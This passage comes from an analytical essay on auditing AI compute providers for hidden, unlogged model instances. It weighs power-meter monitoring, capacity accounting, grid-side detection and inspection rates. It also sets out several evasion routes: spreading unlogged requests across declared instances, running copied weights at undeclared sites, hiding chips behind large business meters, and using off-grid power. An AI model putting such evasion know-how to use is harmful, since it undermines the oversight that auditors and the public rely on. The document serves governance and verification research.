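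The last of these, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), looks for the regular rhythm of a training run in a single power meter's readings. This method would be the easiest to install, since one meter covers the whole site. Readings from the chips' own sensors cost nothing extra, but the provider controls the chips that report them.

All four studies test for training, whereas W does inference. Kimpson's monitor accepts inference at any time, and W runs the same model in the same way as the declared instances, so its current should look normal and not trigger an alarm. The monitor's perfect score on 188 training episodes doesn't show whether it can find an unlogged inference instance.

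The method could still help if the provider had to declare when each chip was idle. Current distinguishes idling from inference very clearly. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An auditor could therefore probably detect W on a chip declared idle. The provider would then have to run W on chips it had declared busy, and log enough genuine requests to account for the time those chips were busy.

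### Room for 125 instances

Suppose an auditor combines these methods and accounts for a cluster's capacity to within 1%. If the cluster has 100,000 chips, the remaining 1% is 1,000 chips, enough for

1,000 / 8 = 125 instances of eight chips each.

At 2,000 tokens a second each, 1,000 chips could produce about 173 billion tokens a day. To rule out even one eight-chip instance among 100,000 chips, the auditor would need an error below 0.008%. A smaller provider would be easier to check. If it had 425 declared instances of eight chips each, or 3,400 chips in total, a 1% error would leave room for four more instances, and the auditor would need an error below 0.24% to rule out even one.

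Even 1% is optimistic on present evidence. The lowest limit that Kimpson and colleagues found for a power meter, with every assumption in the auditor's favour, was 5.9% of one chip's capacity. They don't extend this figure to whole facilities, where a provider could choose how to spread its work across chips. If the same percentage applied to all 100,000 chips, there would be room for about 737 unlogged instances.

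Measuring for longer won't necessarily help. Random noise in a meter averages out over time, but a wrong assumption about the software's efficiency or the energy used per operation produces the same error every day.

The provider could also do the same amount of unlogged work without setting aside 1,000 chips, by having each of 12,500 declared instances spend 14 minutes a day on insiders' requests. Every machine would hold the weights it was supposed to, and the number of instances would match the declaration. Memory tests and a count of instances would therefore find nothing wrong, although many requests would be missing from the log.

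An error of 1% may be small enough for other purposes. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips over months, and 1,000 chips are at or below the bottom of that range. The same measurements could therefore support an agreement to limit large training runs, but not a provider's claim that it has no unlogged instances.

### Copies at undeclared sites

A perfect account of 100,000 known chips wouldn't cover one machine in another building. Someone could have copied the weights to a disk before the auditor installed any taps. To rule out W altogether, the auditor would have to find every other site that could run it.

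Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how well power monitoring on the US electricity grid could reveal training runs spread over many small sites, the smallest with 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. With cooling, a site of that size draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical American households. It would stand out on a home's meter, and usually on a business's own meter, because few businesses use so much power around the clock.

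Utilities have already found loads of this size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and reduced annual theft by more than 80%.

A more careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a large business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough power to hide 16 chips, and that inspectors would have to visit them. A big training run would need many such sites, which helps the inspectors. If N sites could be hiding chips, m of them are, and inspectors visit n at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

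1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ.

For a 95% chance within two years, Parshall calculates:

| Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 131 | 2,649 |
| 13 | 24,112 |

By the same formula, detecting a single hidden site would take about 112,000 inspections a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year.

W would be harder to find than Parshall's smallest site. Eight H100 chips draw about 13 kilowatts, so more businesses could hide them. Unlike a long training run, W could also work only during office hours, when the rest of the building is using power.

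Inspections might still deter a provider that has a lot to lose. According to Parshall, a rational operator cheats only if

P × penalty < (1 − P) × gain,

where P is the chance of getting caught. With 3,000 inspections a year, the chance of finding one site among 235,000 within two years is about 2.6%. The penalty would have to be about 38 times the gain to deter the operator.

Parshall assumes that the grid's readings are trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment of power monitoring, even for much larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which a utility would notice but couldn't distinguish from other industrial uses by the amount alone. The operator could also generate power off the grid. If the site is in another country, an auditor might not have access to the utility's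 data.

The remaining evidence would have to come from people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, and point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees who might report a violation. A single hidden machine involves far fewer people. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 chips needs a hardware technician to visit only about once a year.
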